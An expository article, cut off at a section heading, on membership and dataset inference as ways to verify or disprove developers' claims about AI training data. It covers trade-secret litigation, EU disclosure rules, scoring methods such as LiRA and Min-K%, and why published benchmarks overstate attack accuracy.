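# Membership and dataset inference as evidence about AI training data and as a source of leaks

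## What a verifier wants to confirm and what a developer wants to keep secret

Membership inference and dataset inference are statistical tests for finding out which data a developer used to train an AI model. In membership inference, someone queries the model and judges from its responses whether a particular text was in the training data. Dataset inference pools the evidence from many texts to judge whether the developer used a whole collection, such as a newspaper's archive. Computer scientists first studied membership inference as an attack on privacy, since knowing that a person's record was in a hospital's training data can reveal something about that person. The same tests could also help a verifier, meaning any party that checks a developer's claims about its training data, such as a regulator, a treaty body, a court's expert or an independent auditor. Much of the recent work concerns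 large language models, the systems behind chatbots, whose developers seldom publish what they trained on.

### A list of sources as a trade secret

A lawsuit in California shows why developers keep details of their training data secret. Since 1 January 2026, a state law, Assembly Bill 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, how many data points they contain and whether the developer cleaned them. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued three days before the law took effect. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI argued in its complaint that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public."

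xAI gave its reasons at more length in its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), using legal text as an example. Many developers would take court opinions from the courts' own websites, but a few might also use less obvious sources, such as the legal site Justia or the Government Publishing Office, and end up with a better model. xAI argues that if it revealed details of its datasets, competitors would immediately acquire whatever they were missing. It claims the same protection for the size of its datasets and for its cleaning methods.

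Suppose a verifier asks whether xAI trained Grok on Justia's collection. By the motion's reasoning, a yes or no would reveal part of the secret. xAI has since argued on appeal that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The summary xAI did publish names only broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material, so a verifier cannot tell from it whether Justia's collection was used.

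The courts have not settled whether such a list deserves protection. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found xAI's argument too general because the company never alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. A federal appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November.

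Developers have other reasons for secrecy. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) mentions the high cost of assembling a dataset, the privacy of the people whose data it contains and the legal risk of reproducing copyrighted works. It also mentions developers who would have to disclose that they had knowingly trained on illegally collected data. A verifier may exist to detect such training, but it has good reason to accommodate the other three concerns.

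### Inclusion, exclusion and completeness claims

An **inclusion claim** is a claim that the developer used certain data. Copyright suits often depend on one. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the developer of the Claude models over its use of books. The *Bartz v Anthropic stipulation re training data* (2025) let their side inspect data at Anthropic's San Francisco offices or at a secure place of the company's choosing.

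A developer makes an **exclusion claim** when it says that it did not use certain data. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives the example of a developer showing a regulator that its training data contains no dangerous knowledge. Harack expects the same techniques to help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an AI treaty. A developer that reports a good score on a public benchmark also implicitly claims that the model did not train on the answers.

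A **completeness claim** states that a list covers all the data that the developer used. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to demanding one. The template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training. Developers must name the main datasets, list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped (ranked by the amount of content) and describe all other sources in prose, which the Commission says is "to ensure completeness." Developers can still keep much secret, because the template does not require the exact mix of sources, accepts sizes within three very broad ranges, and lets them describe a third party's private dataset in general terms if the public does not already know about it.

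Nobody checks these summaries against the model. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the notice rules out checks on whether a developer used specific content. The Commission recommends that developers voluntarily tell rights holders, on request, whether they used domains missing from the list, but rights holders must rely on the developer's word. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) had found only five published summaries by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major provider. Enforcement started only that August, and the AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

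The three claims need different amounts of evidence. Showing that a text was in the training data proves an inclusion claim about that text, and it can also disprove an exclusion or completeness claim. Proving an exclusion or completeness claim is much harder. For exclusion, the verifier must rule out every copy of the forbidden data. For completeness, it must rule out everything that is not on the list, which no one can enumerate. Tests on a model's behaviour produce evidence that data was in the training set, so they suit inclusion claims best.

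### How a language model scores a text

These tests rely on a number called the **loss**. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To find the loss of a text, one takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative logarithm of each and averages them:

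loss = −(1/n) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ]

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given the ones before it. For example, the text "Judges read long briefs" has four tokens if each word counts as one. The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | Probability before training on the text | Negative log | Probability after | Negative log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
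| Judges | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| read | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| long | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| briefs | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| **Loss (average)** | | **2.13** | | **1.51** |

The unlikely word "read" contributes most to the loss. Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives the probability of the whole text, which rises twelvefold, from 0.0002 to 0.0024.

The loss falls because training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers it learns) to reduce it. The developer's software computes the loss on a batch of training texts, works out which direction to move each weight to reduce that loss, and moves every weight a small step that way. It repeats this with new batches until the data or the budget runs out. Each text in the training data, called a member, is therefore used in at least one update meant to lower the loss on that text. A text outside the data, a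 non-member, also becomes easier to predict as the model learns English and the subject matter, but only to the extent that it resembles the members.

A test has to detect the difference between these two effects, which can be very small in a large model. The developer may train on a text only once among trillions of tokens, and the later training steps use other texts. The drop in the table is much larger than one should expect from a single pass. xAI's motion describes developers feeding datasets to models "so that they can memorize and then extrapolate from the information." That is a lawyer's summary, and it doesn't specify how much a model retains of any particular text.

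### What the verifier can see

Whether a verifier can compute a loss depends on its access. With **text-only** access, as in a chat window, it sees just the words the model generates. It can estimate a token's probability by repeating a query and counting the answers, but a token with a probability of 0.02 appears about once in fifty tries, so even a rough estimate for "read" takes hundreds of queries. According to Harack, developers generally give outside evaluators text-only access.

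With **text and token probabilities**, the verifier can fill in the table directly if the interface returns the probability of every token in the submitted text. If it returns only the few most likely tokens for each position, it may omit unlikely words like "read", which contribute most to the loss.

At both of these levels the developer can see the questions, which is a problem when the verifier also has something to keep secret. Harack points out that a test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and that a developer who knows the test in detail can train a model to pass it.

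With the **weights**, the verifier can run the model on its own machines, on as many texts as it likes, without telling the developer which ones. It can also examine the model's internal calculations or train it further. The loss is the same as an honest interface would return, so for this purpose the main gains are volume, privacy and not having to trust the interface. A developer can release the weights and still keep the training data private. *Training Witnesses* (2026), a proposal for certifying training runs, describes an open-weight release as one that includes the model's parameters and the evaluation data but not the training data, the training procedure or the settings.

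A verifier with the full training transcript has the data, the order in which the developer used it, the settings, and the intermediate weights the developer saved during training. The verifier can then check for inclusion mostly by searching the data.

Courts have ordered access to training data under strict limits. The *Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024) required OpenAI to show its training data in a secure room, for attorneys' eyes only. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a suit by authors, the court ordered the company to produce a complete English dataset but sealed the dataset's size and technical specifications, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). Such access can answer very well whether a dataset includes particular material. It is less useful for confirming completeness, because inspecting a dataset does not show that the developer trained the model on that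 dataset and nothing else.

In practice, there are many intermediate levels of access, and Reuel and colleagues consider it an open question which kinds of audit each level allows.

### Deciding from a score, and how often the decision is wrong

A low loss alone is weak evidence that a text was in the training data, since some texts are easy to predict anyway. A verifier therefore uses a hypothesis test, in which the null hypothesis is that the text was not in the training data. The verifier computes a score, which can be the loss or a more refined measure, and compares it with a threshold. The verifier rejects the null hypothesis only if the score would be surprising under that hypothesis.

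Suppose that a verifier has ten texts whose status it already knows, and finds these losses:

- members: 1.2, 1.6, 1.9, 2.3, 2.8
- non-members: 1.8, 2.2, 2.5, 2.9, 3.3

The test calls a text a member if its loss is below 2.0. It catches three of the five members, so the **true positive rate** is 60%. It also wrongly flags one of the five non-members, the one at 1.8, so the **false positive rate** is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 1.7 removes the false positive, but then the test catches only two members. Having no false positives among five non-members is also weak evidence that the test is reliable, because a test that wrongly flags 45% of all non-members would still flag none of the five about one time in twenty.

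The **AUC** (area under the curve) summarizes the test across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores as more member-like than a randomly chosen non-member. The ten texts form 25 pairs of one member and one non-member. The member has the lower loss in 19 of them, so the AUC is 19/25, or 0.76. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

A verifier usually cares more about the test's false positive rate than its AUC of 0.76. If the verifier checks 10,000 texts, of which 100 are members, with the threshold at 2.0, it will correctly flag about 60 members and wrongly flag about 1,980 non-members, so roughly 97% of the flagged texts will be non-members. The test also misses 40% of members, so a developer cannot prove that a text was excluded by pointing to its high loss.

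### Why a working test also leaks

All of this assumes that the model's behaviour depends on which texts were in the training data. If Grok gave exactly the same probabilities whether or not xAI had trained it on Justia's collection, no test based on queries could do better than an AUC of 0.5, and xAI's source would stay secret from everyone who can only query the model, including the verifier. If the probabilities do differ, the verifier can detect the difference, and so can a competitor with the same access who runs the same test. The terms for each can still differ, such as how many queries it may send, how much detail it gets back and who learns the result.

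When the same dependence is strong enough, a model may reveal more than the name of a source. It may reproduce passages of its training text to someone who did not have them, which researchers call extraction. Reuel and colleagues list verifying training data and preventing its extraction as separate open problems, the first under verification and the second under security, and warn that some goals of AI governance may be in tension. These two goals conflict fairly directly. A developer that removed every trace of individual texts from its model would protect its sources and the private data in them, but a verifier who can only send queries would then have nothing to measure, whether or not the developer's claims were true.

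## Testing whether one text was in the training data

A text can have a low loss just because it is easy to predict, so most tests on single texts adjust the loss for predictability.

### Scores that use only the developer's model

The simplest score is the loss itself, without any adjustment. In the earlier example with ten texts, the test called a text x with loss L(x) a member if

L(x) < τ

with a threshold τ of 2.0. This takes one run of the text through the model.

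One correction uses zlib, a common compression program that shortens a file by replacing repeated strings with pointers to earlier ones. The verifier divides the text's total negative log-probability by its size after compression, Z(x):

zlib ratio = n × L(x) / Z(x)

A low ratio of a model's total loss on a text to the text's compressed size suggests that the text was in the training data. Suppose two 400-token passages both have an average loss of 1.5 per token, for a total of 600. The first repeats one contract clause with small changes and compresses to 300 bytes, so its ratio is 2.0. The second is varied prose that compresses to 900 bytes, so its ratio is 0.67. Repetition explains the model's low loss on the first passage but not on the second, so the second is more likely to have been in the training data.

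Min-K% Prob uses only the tokens that the model found hardest. The reasoning is that an unfamiliar text will probably contain a few very surprising words, and that training on the text makes those words less surprising. The verifier takes the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, a set S, and averages their negative logarithms:

Min-K% = −(1/|S|) × (sum of ln pᵢ over the tokens in S)

With K at 50, the score for "Judges read long briefs" uses only "Judges" and "read", its two least likely words. The score was 3.11 before training on the sentence and 2.56 afterwards. Interfaces that return only the most likely tokens weaken this score most, because it depends entirely on the unlikely ones.

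A newer idea is to compare the loss with the model's own uncertainty. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, subtract a multiple of the entropy, which is the loss the model would expect on average given the probabilities it assigned:

score = L(x) − λ × H(x)

Here H(x) is the entropy averaged over the text, and λ sets the size of the correction. Suppose the model gave the actual next word a probability of 0.5, a loss of 0.69. If it gave the other 0.5 to a single alternative, the entropy is also 0.69, and with λ at 1 the score is zero. If it spread the other 0.5 evenly over 500 words, the entropy is 3.80 and the score is −3.11. The second case is stronger evidence of membership, because the model gave the actual word a much higher probability than any of the many alternatives. Ke and colleagues also count each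 token only the first time it occurs in the text, since repeats are easy to predict. The verifier needs the full probability distribution at every position, which usually means having the weights.

### Comparing with models trained with and without the text

All of these scores estimate how hard a text is. A verifier with enough computing power can instead measure this difficulty by training reference models, whose training data the verifier knows. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in 2022, is among the strongest tests of this kind.

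The verifier starts with a large pool of texts that includes the one in question. It trains many reference models with the same architecture and settings as the developer's model, each on a random half of the pool. About half of the reference models will have trained on the text. The verifier computes the text's loss under every reference model and fits one normal curve to the losses from models trained with the text and another to the losses from models trained without it. The score is the height of the first curve divided by the height of the second, both at the loss that the developer's model gives the text:

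LiRA score = p_in(L(x)) / p_out(L(x))

Suppose the reference models trained without the text give it an average loss of 2.13, those trained with it give 2.05, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the developer's model gives a loss of 2.04, the score is about 5, so that loss is five times as likely if the text was a member. At a loss of 2.12, the score is about 0.4, so that loss is more likely if the text was not a member. The fixed threshold of 2.0 would have rejected the text at either loss. It would have accepted an easier text, with average losses of 1.20 and 1.12, whether or not that text was a member.

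The verifier can use the same reference models to test every text in the pool, but it has to know the developer's architecture and settings, have similar data, and pay to train the models. The offline version costs less because it uses only models trained without the text. It measures how unusual the loss of the developer's model on the text would be for such a model. The cheapest version uses a single reference model, and the score is that model's loss on the text minus the loss of the developer's model.

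| Score | What the verifier compares the loss with | What it must get from the developer's model | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | A fixed number | Probability of each token in the text | One run of the text |
| zlib ratio | The compressed size of the text | Same | One run, plus compression |
| Min-K% Prob | A fixed number, on the hardest tokens only | Same | One run |
| Loss minus entropy | The model's own uncertainty | Full distribution at every position | One run |
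| Single reference model | The other model's loss | Probability of each token | Two runs, plus training the reference if no suitable one exists |
| LiRA | Losses under models trained with and without the text | Probability of each token, plus architecture and settings | Training dozens or hundreds of models |

### LiRA on models trained on billions of tokens

Because LiRA takes so much computation, researchers for years tried it only on small models and datasets, while simpler tests on larger models often did no better than guessing. It was unclear whether the tests were too weak or the models retained too little of their training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) addressed this question in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language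 model, and between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. The training data came from C4, a public collection of web pages. In the largest experiment, each model trained on half of a pool of about 100 million texts. Earlier studies had used fewer than 100,000 texts.

The researchers trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, following a well-known rule for using computing power efficiently. They made a single pass over the data, as developers of large models often do. Each test used 128 reference models, about 64 of which had the text in their training data. With a model of 140 million parameters, doubling the number of reference models to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

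| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 44 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC after one pass | 0.592 | 0.620 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

LiRA beat guessing at every model size but never reached 0.7. Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly equal results across sizes, since they increased the data in proportion to the model, and they have no firm explanation for the drop at 489 million parameters. When they instead trained every model on the same 8.3 million texts, LiRA identified more members in the larger models. This suggests that LiRA's success depends on a model's size relative to its data. The largest model is very small by current standards, so these results can't be extrapolated to the models a regulator would care about.

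Membership inference worked much better when the model trained on the same texts more than once. A model with 44 million parameters, trained for one pass over 2.2 million texts, gave an AUC of 0.620. When the researchers trained the same architecture for two passes over half of those texts, which kept the total number of tokens the same, the AUC rose to 0.744. With 140 million parameters and about 524,000 texts, the AUC was 0.604 after one pass, 0.864 after two, 0.944 after three, and close to 1 by the thirteenth. A verifier therefore has a much better chance of detecting data that the developer repeated, such as a small, carefully chosen set, than web pages that it used once. But for the 44-million-parameter model, the second pass did not help at very low false positive rates, which a verifier would need in order to accuse a developer.

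Texts seen late in training were easier to detect than those seen early, because later updates had partly overwritten what the model learned from the early ones. Longer texts and texts with rarer words also tended to be easier to detect.

The results for individual texts were unstable. Hayes and colleagues repeated the test on 64 models that had all trained on a given text, and did this for nearly 17 million texts. On average LiRA gave the text a 54% chance of being a member, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points from model to model. The same text can thus look like a member of one model and a non-member of another, depending on the random order of the data and the other texts in the training set. Even LiRA's most confident answers were often wrong. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores for one model, 287 were non-members, from a pool in which half the texts were members.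 (The 713 members were no easier to extract.)

### Cheaper scores on matched texts

Few verifiers could train 128 copies of a large model, so it matters how well scores that don't need those copies perform. Early reports put their AUC at about 0.8, but many relied on tests like WikiMIA, a benchmark whose members are Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and whose non-members are articles from after 2023. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that a simple classifier that looked only at which words an article contained, and never queried a model, caught 94.7% of WikiMIA's members at a false positive rate of 5%. It did better than the best published attack on that benchmark.

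The attacks did much worse when researchers controlled for such differences. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters trained on the Pile, a public dataset, and found that the attacks barely beat guessing in most settings. Wang and colleagues later split the data more cleanly. They took a version of a model saved partway through training, and used texts it had already been trained on as members and texts that came later in training as non-members. Since the developers had shuffled the data, the two groups differ only by chance. On the Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the loss, the zlib ratio and Min-K% all had AUCs between 0.489 and 0.513, indistinguishable from guessing.

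The broadest test so far is *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026). It uses OLMo 2, a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) has released all the training data. The benchmark covers nine kinds of text, such as web pages, academic papers, code and maths problems. It also covers all three stages of training: pre-training on trillions of tokens, a shorter mid-training stage on better data, and post-training, which turns the model into an assistant.

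For non-members, Shi and colleagues used texts from the same sources that AI2 had left out. They kept a text only if less than 20% of its 13-token sequences appeared anywhere in the training data. They then matched the members to the non-members in three ways:

- **Quality.** Where AI2 had filtered a source by a quality score, the members were texts just above its cut-off and the non-members texts just below.
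- **Date.** Where dates were available, an algorithm picked members with the same average date and spread of dates as the non-members.
- **Wording.** The same algorithm picked members whose word frequencies were as close as possible to those of the non-members, with equal numbers of texts and nearly equal total length.

As a check, a classifier trained on the words alone had an AUC within 0.02 of 0.5 for every kind of text, so the wording no longer indicated whether a text was in the training data.

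Shi and colleagues ran 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Fifteen needed no labelled examples, and the other three were trained on texts labelled as in or out of the models' training data. The zlib ratio, one of the simplest scores, and the best trained attack tied for the highest AUC, 0.68. Min-K% got 0.66, and perplexity, which ranks texts exactly as the loss does, got 0.65. The 15 untrained attacks averaged 0.58. Training on labelled examples helped little, and the best trained attack fell to 0.61 on kinds of text it had not been trained on.

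The figure of 0.68 is an average over very different cases. Among attacks with an overall AUC of at least 0.60, the average AUC was 0.86 on three sets of curated maths problems and 0.59 on everything else. On academic papers it was 0.50. Mathematical content alone doesn't explain the difference, because the AUC on maths web pages was only 0.57. Repetition doesn't explain it either, because the web pages appeared in the training data about nine times each and were much harder to detect than one of the maths sets, whose texts appeared 1.5 times on average. The maths result also held for the newer OLMo 3 models, where the AUC on grade-school word problems was between 0.95 and 1.00. These attacks are therefore much more promising for a verifier who suspects that a developer trained on the answers to a public maths benchmark than for a newspaper that wants to know whether a single article was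 used.

Larger models were somewhat easier to test, though the improvement had nearly levelled off by 32 billion parameters. The average AUC of the untrained attacks was 0.56 at 1 billion parameters, 0.58 at 7 billion, 0.60 at 13 billion and 0.61 at 32 billion. The AUC of the zlib ratio still rose slightly between the last two sizes, from 0.70 to 0.72.

Shi and colleagues then drew the members at random, without matching, for seven of the nine kinds of text. Some attacks looked far better and others far worse, with AUCs changing by up to 0.42. On the maths web pages, the AUC of perplexity rose by 0.29 and that of the zlib ratio fell by 0.31, although the models and the non-members were the same. An AUC from unmatched data can therefore be too high or too low.

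### From an AUC of 0.68 to a list of suspects

To estimate how many members a verifier could find with an AUC of 0.68, suppose that the scores of members and non-members both follow normal curves with the same spread, and that members score higher. The AUC then depends only on the distance d between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below z standard deviations from its average. An AUC of 0.68 gives a d of 0.66. For a false positive rate of 1%, the verifier must put the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the non-members' average, which is 1.67 above the members' average. Only about 5% of members score that high.

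Suppose the verifier checks 10,000 texts, of which 10% are members. It flags about 48 of the 1,000 members and 90 of the 9,000 non-members. Only about a third of the flagged texts are members, and the verifier misses more than 950 members. The share of flagged texts that are members would rise to about 83% if half of the 10,000 texts were members, and fall to about 5% if 1% were. These figures assume that the verifier can set the threshold correctly, which requires knowing how the model would score the texts if it had not been trained on them.

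A recent experiment suggests that even these numbers are optimistic. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the 50-billion-token mid-training stage of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, using AI2's data in the same order. The only planned change was to swap in 7,814 documents, each picked by coin flip from a pair with the same source and about the same length and difficulty. AI2's own version of the model, which had trained on the same data except for the swapped documents, then served as a closer reference model than any real verifier could get.

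In the 4,832 pairs where both documents were new to the model and the member appeared once in the training data, training on the member raised its average log-probability by 0.022 per token relative to its partner. This is about one twenty-eighth of the drop in loss in the invented example about judges. The member gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, but the effect was nearly useless for deciding whether a single document was in the training data. Comparing the two models' losses gave an AUC of 0.767 and caught 3.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate. If the scores had followed normal curves of equal width with that AUC, the test would have caught about 10%.

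The main difficulty was that log-probabilities also rose for documents outside the training data (non-members), because the model had trained on similar documents. The rise averaged 0.024 per token but varied widely between documents. Among arXiv papers (scientific preprints), non-members gained 0.042, while membership itself added only 0.023. A verifier without comparable non-members could easily mistake the effect of similar training documents for the effect of membership.

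| Reference available to the verifier | AUC | True positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| AI2's run with the same data order | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| AI2's run with a different data order | 0.745 | 3.7% |
| The public model from before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% |
| None (loss alone) | 0.519 | 1.4% |

Using the best reference, Banaei and colleagues also measured what share of flagged documents would be members. The share would be 79% if half of the candidates were members, 17% if 5% were, and below 1% if 0.2% were, which is about the proportion of the training data that they had replaced.

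Single documents become testable under some conditions. When the researchers set a separate threshold for each kind of text, they caught 52% of the short posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, but only 5.5% of the arXiv papers. Dividing each document's score by an estimate of its random error raised the overall rate with separate thresholds from 16.5% to 31.4%. Repetition also helped: the true positive rate for arXiv papers rose from 6% for one copy to 14% for two, 41% for four and 79% for eight, although these figures rest on only about 100 papers for each number of copies. The AUC was still 0.697 after the researchers had post-trained both versions into assistants with AI2's recipe. The same small effect becomes strong evidence when a verifier can pool it over a set of well-matched documents.

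### Stronger tests from 2026

Several attacks published this year score much higher than these, but those scores come from either unmatched data or a different kind of training.

Ke and colleagues report that subtracting the entropy improves the average AUC by up to 3.5%. Their results include WikiMIA and a similar benchmark built from Stack Exchange posts, both of which split members from non-members by date. Banaei and colleagues' matched experiment included a version of this score with λ fixed at 1 and repeated tokens included. Its AUC of 0.566 was the highest among the scores that need no reference model.

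Some new attacks need only the model's text output. Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, ask the model for the next word many times at every position in the text and measure how close its answers are in meaning to the real word. They then repeat this with unrelated non-member texts placed in front and measure how much the agreement changes. At their reduced setting of ten samples per word, testing a 32-word text takes about 620 sampled words. On commercial models, the attack's AUC was 0.867 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.754 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.757 for GPT-5 Chat.

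Yi and Li's members were Wikipedia texts about events from 2015 and 2016, and their non-members were about events from March to September 2025. A model can predict text about 2016 well because thousands of other pages describe the same events, so their results on these texts don't show that the attack detects particular articles. On MIMIR, a benchmark that Duan and colleagues built from the Pile, the attack had an average AUC of about 0.70, slightly below that of the plain loss. MIMIR is not fully clean either, because its makers removed overlapping texts only from the non-members. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that a classifier using only the words of the texts reached an AUC of 0.86 on some parts of MIMIR.

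The other group of attacks targets fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a much smaller dataset. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pop Quiz Attack*, turned each text into four multiple-choice questions and classified it as a member if the model answered at least two correctly. The test needs only the model's text output. Its average AUC was 0.873 over six models, but the researchers had first fine-tuned those models on the member texts. The rule is lenient, since with four options per question a model guessing at random would pass about 26% of the time.

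The strongest result of this kind comes from *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026). The attack uses only the tokens where the fine-tuned model's first guess is wrong, and compares the probabilities that the fine-tuned and original models give the correct token. The score is the total increase in log-probability divided by the total decrease. Fine-tuning on a text tends to raise the probability of the correct tokens even where the model still guesses wrong. Members and non-members came from the same datasets, with 10,000 of each. On GPT-2, after three passes over a set of Wikipedia texts, the attack identified 66.3% of members at a 1% false positive rate, with an AUC of 0.98.

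That is a far better result than any of the tests on ordinary pre-training text, and a verifier could use the attack to check a developer who adapted a public model with private data. The attack needs token probabilities from the model both before and after fine-tuning, and its success depends on the fine-tuning method. On a set of news articles, it caught 82.6% of members when Ilić and colleagues had updated all of GPT-2's weights, but only 1.5% when they had used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones.

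## Why a high score does not prove that a text was used

Suppose a newspaper finds that a commercial chatbot gives one of its articles an unusually low loss, and cites this in court as evidence that the developer trained on the article. The developer can answer that the model would have predicted the article well without training on it. The newspaper then has to show that its test has a low false positive rate on that article. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that nobody outside the company can find out this rate. They conclude that membership inference cannot prove what a large commercial model was trained on, and that better scores will not change this.

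### The same model without the text

Zhang and colleagues describe the null hypothesis as a coin flip. Imagine that the developer has collected the article along with everything else, flips a coin, and deletes the article if the coin lands tails. The null hypothesis is that it landed tails. The false positive rate is then a probability over training runs:

FPR = probability that a model trained on all the data except the article gives the article a score that the test flags

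To measure the test's false positive rate, a newspaper would have to train the same model many times without its article and count how often the test still flags the article. It would need the rest of the training data, which the developer keeps secret, along with the developer's training method and enough money to train a large model repeatedly.

To save computation, verifiers usually run the test on texts that they know to be non-members, using the one model they have, and count how many it flags. This measures the test's errors across many texts under one model, but the newspaper needs to know its errors on one text across many models. Zhang and colleagues give an invented example in which the two error rates differ widely. Suppose that models which never trained on the article give it a loss of 0 in half of all training runs and a loss of 1 in the other half, and always give every other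 non-member a loss of 1. A test that flags losses below 0.5 will never flag the other non-members, so its false positive rate will appear to be zero, even though its false positive rate on the article is 50%.

Real models vary less, but in the LiRA experiments on small GPT-2 models, the same text could still look like a member of one model's training set and a non-member of another's.

A verifier can limit the risk of a false positive without retraining the model if the text was chosen at random. If someone drew it from N equally likely alternatives, and the draw had no other effect on the training data, a model that never trained on the text will rank it first among them at most one time in N. Random strings planted on purpose meet these conditions. Ordinary articles and books do not come with a list of equally likely alternatives, and Zhang and colleagues reject three attempts to construct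 one afterwards.

### Non-members from after the cutoff date

The easiest non-members to find are texts written after the developer gathered its data. A verifier can take articles from after the model's cutoff date and set the threshold so that the test flags very few of them. However, the suspected texts are older and differ from these articles in subject and wording. Because of this distribution shift, the threshold may not be reliable for them.

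In *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), Maini, Jia and colleagues tested membership inference on the Pythia models. These models were trained on the Pile, which comes with a validation set that its makers held back at random. The Min-K% score had an AUC close to 0.7 on the WikiMIA benchmark, which compares old Wikipedia articles with recent ones. On Wikipedia articles from the Pile's own training and validation sets, which cover the same period, the AUC was close to 0.5, about what guessing would give.

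Maini and colleagues replaced WikiMIA's members with Wikipedia articles from the validation set and kept its recent articles. The models had trained on neither group, so a sound test would have found no difference. The Min-K% test still separated the groups with an AUC of 0.7, because one group was older than the other.

If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, a verifier who set the threshold to flag 1% of recent articles would flag about 6% of older articles that the model never saw. Out of 10,000 such older articles, the verifier would wrongly flag about 570 instead of the expected 100.

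Classifiers that never query a model also beat the published attacks on benchmarks other than WikiMIA. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built simple classifiers of this kind for eight benchmarks and beat the best published attack on every one. Six of the eight are listed below.

| Benchmark | Members and non-members | Measure | Best attack | No model |
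|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and after 2023 | True positives at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books that GPT-3 had memorized, and books first published in 2023 or later | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| arXiv, all months | All papers in the training data, and papers from the month after | True positives at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month | Papers from the months before and after the cutoff | Same | 2.5% | 2.7% |
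| Project Gutenberg | Old books added to the site before and after February 2019 | Same | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI | Image captions, and machine-translated captions from a similar collection | Same | 2.5% | 8.9% |

Some of the classifiers were very simple. For WikiMIA, one that used only the latest date mentioned in an article caught 52.3% of members at a false positive rate of 5%, which beat the best attack. For the arXiv papers from all months, Das and colleagues guessed that a paper was a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later.

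The Project Gutenberg benchmark included only books published between 1850 and 1910, in an attempt to remove the shift between members and non-members. But the site had changed the standard preface in its files, for instance by linking to pages ending in ".html" instead of ".htm", so the newer files could be recognized. Even without the preface, a classifier identified 16.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate.

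These results mean that a good score on such a benchmark is no evidence that an attack detects membership, since one could score higher without using the model. The published attacks may still detect something other than age and formatting.

A statistical guarantee does not remove the problem if it rests on the same comparison. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, offer a method for picking suspected members out of a collection while keeping the expected share of wrong picks below a chosen limit. They compare each text with n known non-members and compute a p-value:

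p = (1 + number of known non-members that look at least as much like members) / (n + 1)

If four of 999 known non-members look at least as member-like as the text, its p-value is 0.005. A standard procedure then decides how many of the smallest p-values to accept. For 100 texts and a 5% limit on the share of wrong picks, it accepts ten texts if the tenth-smallest p-value is at most 0.005. On WikiMIA, with the same limit, 4.94% of the picks were wrong.

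But the proof requires the known non-members to come from the same distribution as the non-members hidden among the suspects. This is true in WikiMIA, where all the non-members are recent articles, but not for a newspaper's archive. If the developer never used the archive, the hidden non-members are old articles, as in the swap by Maini and colleagues, and p-values based on recent articles come out too small. The method therefore requires a matched set of non-members, as the simple threshold does.

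### Non-members from around the cutoff date

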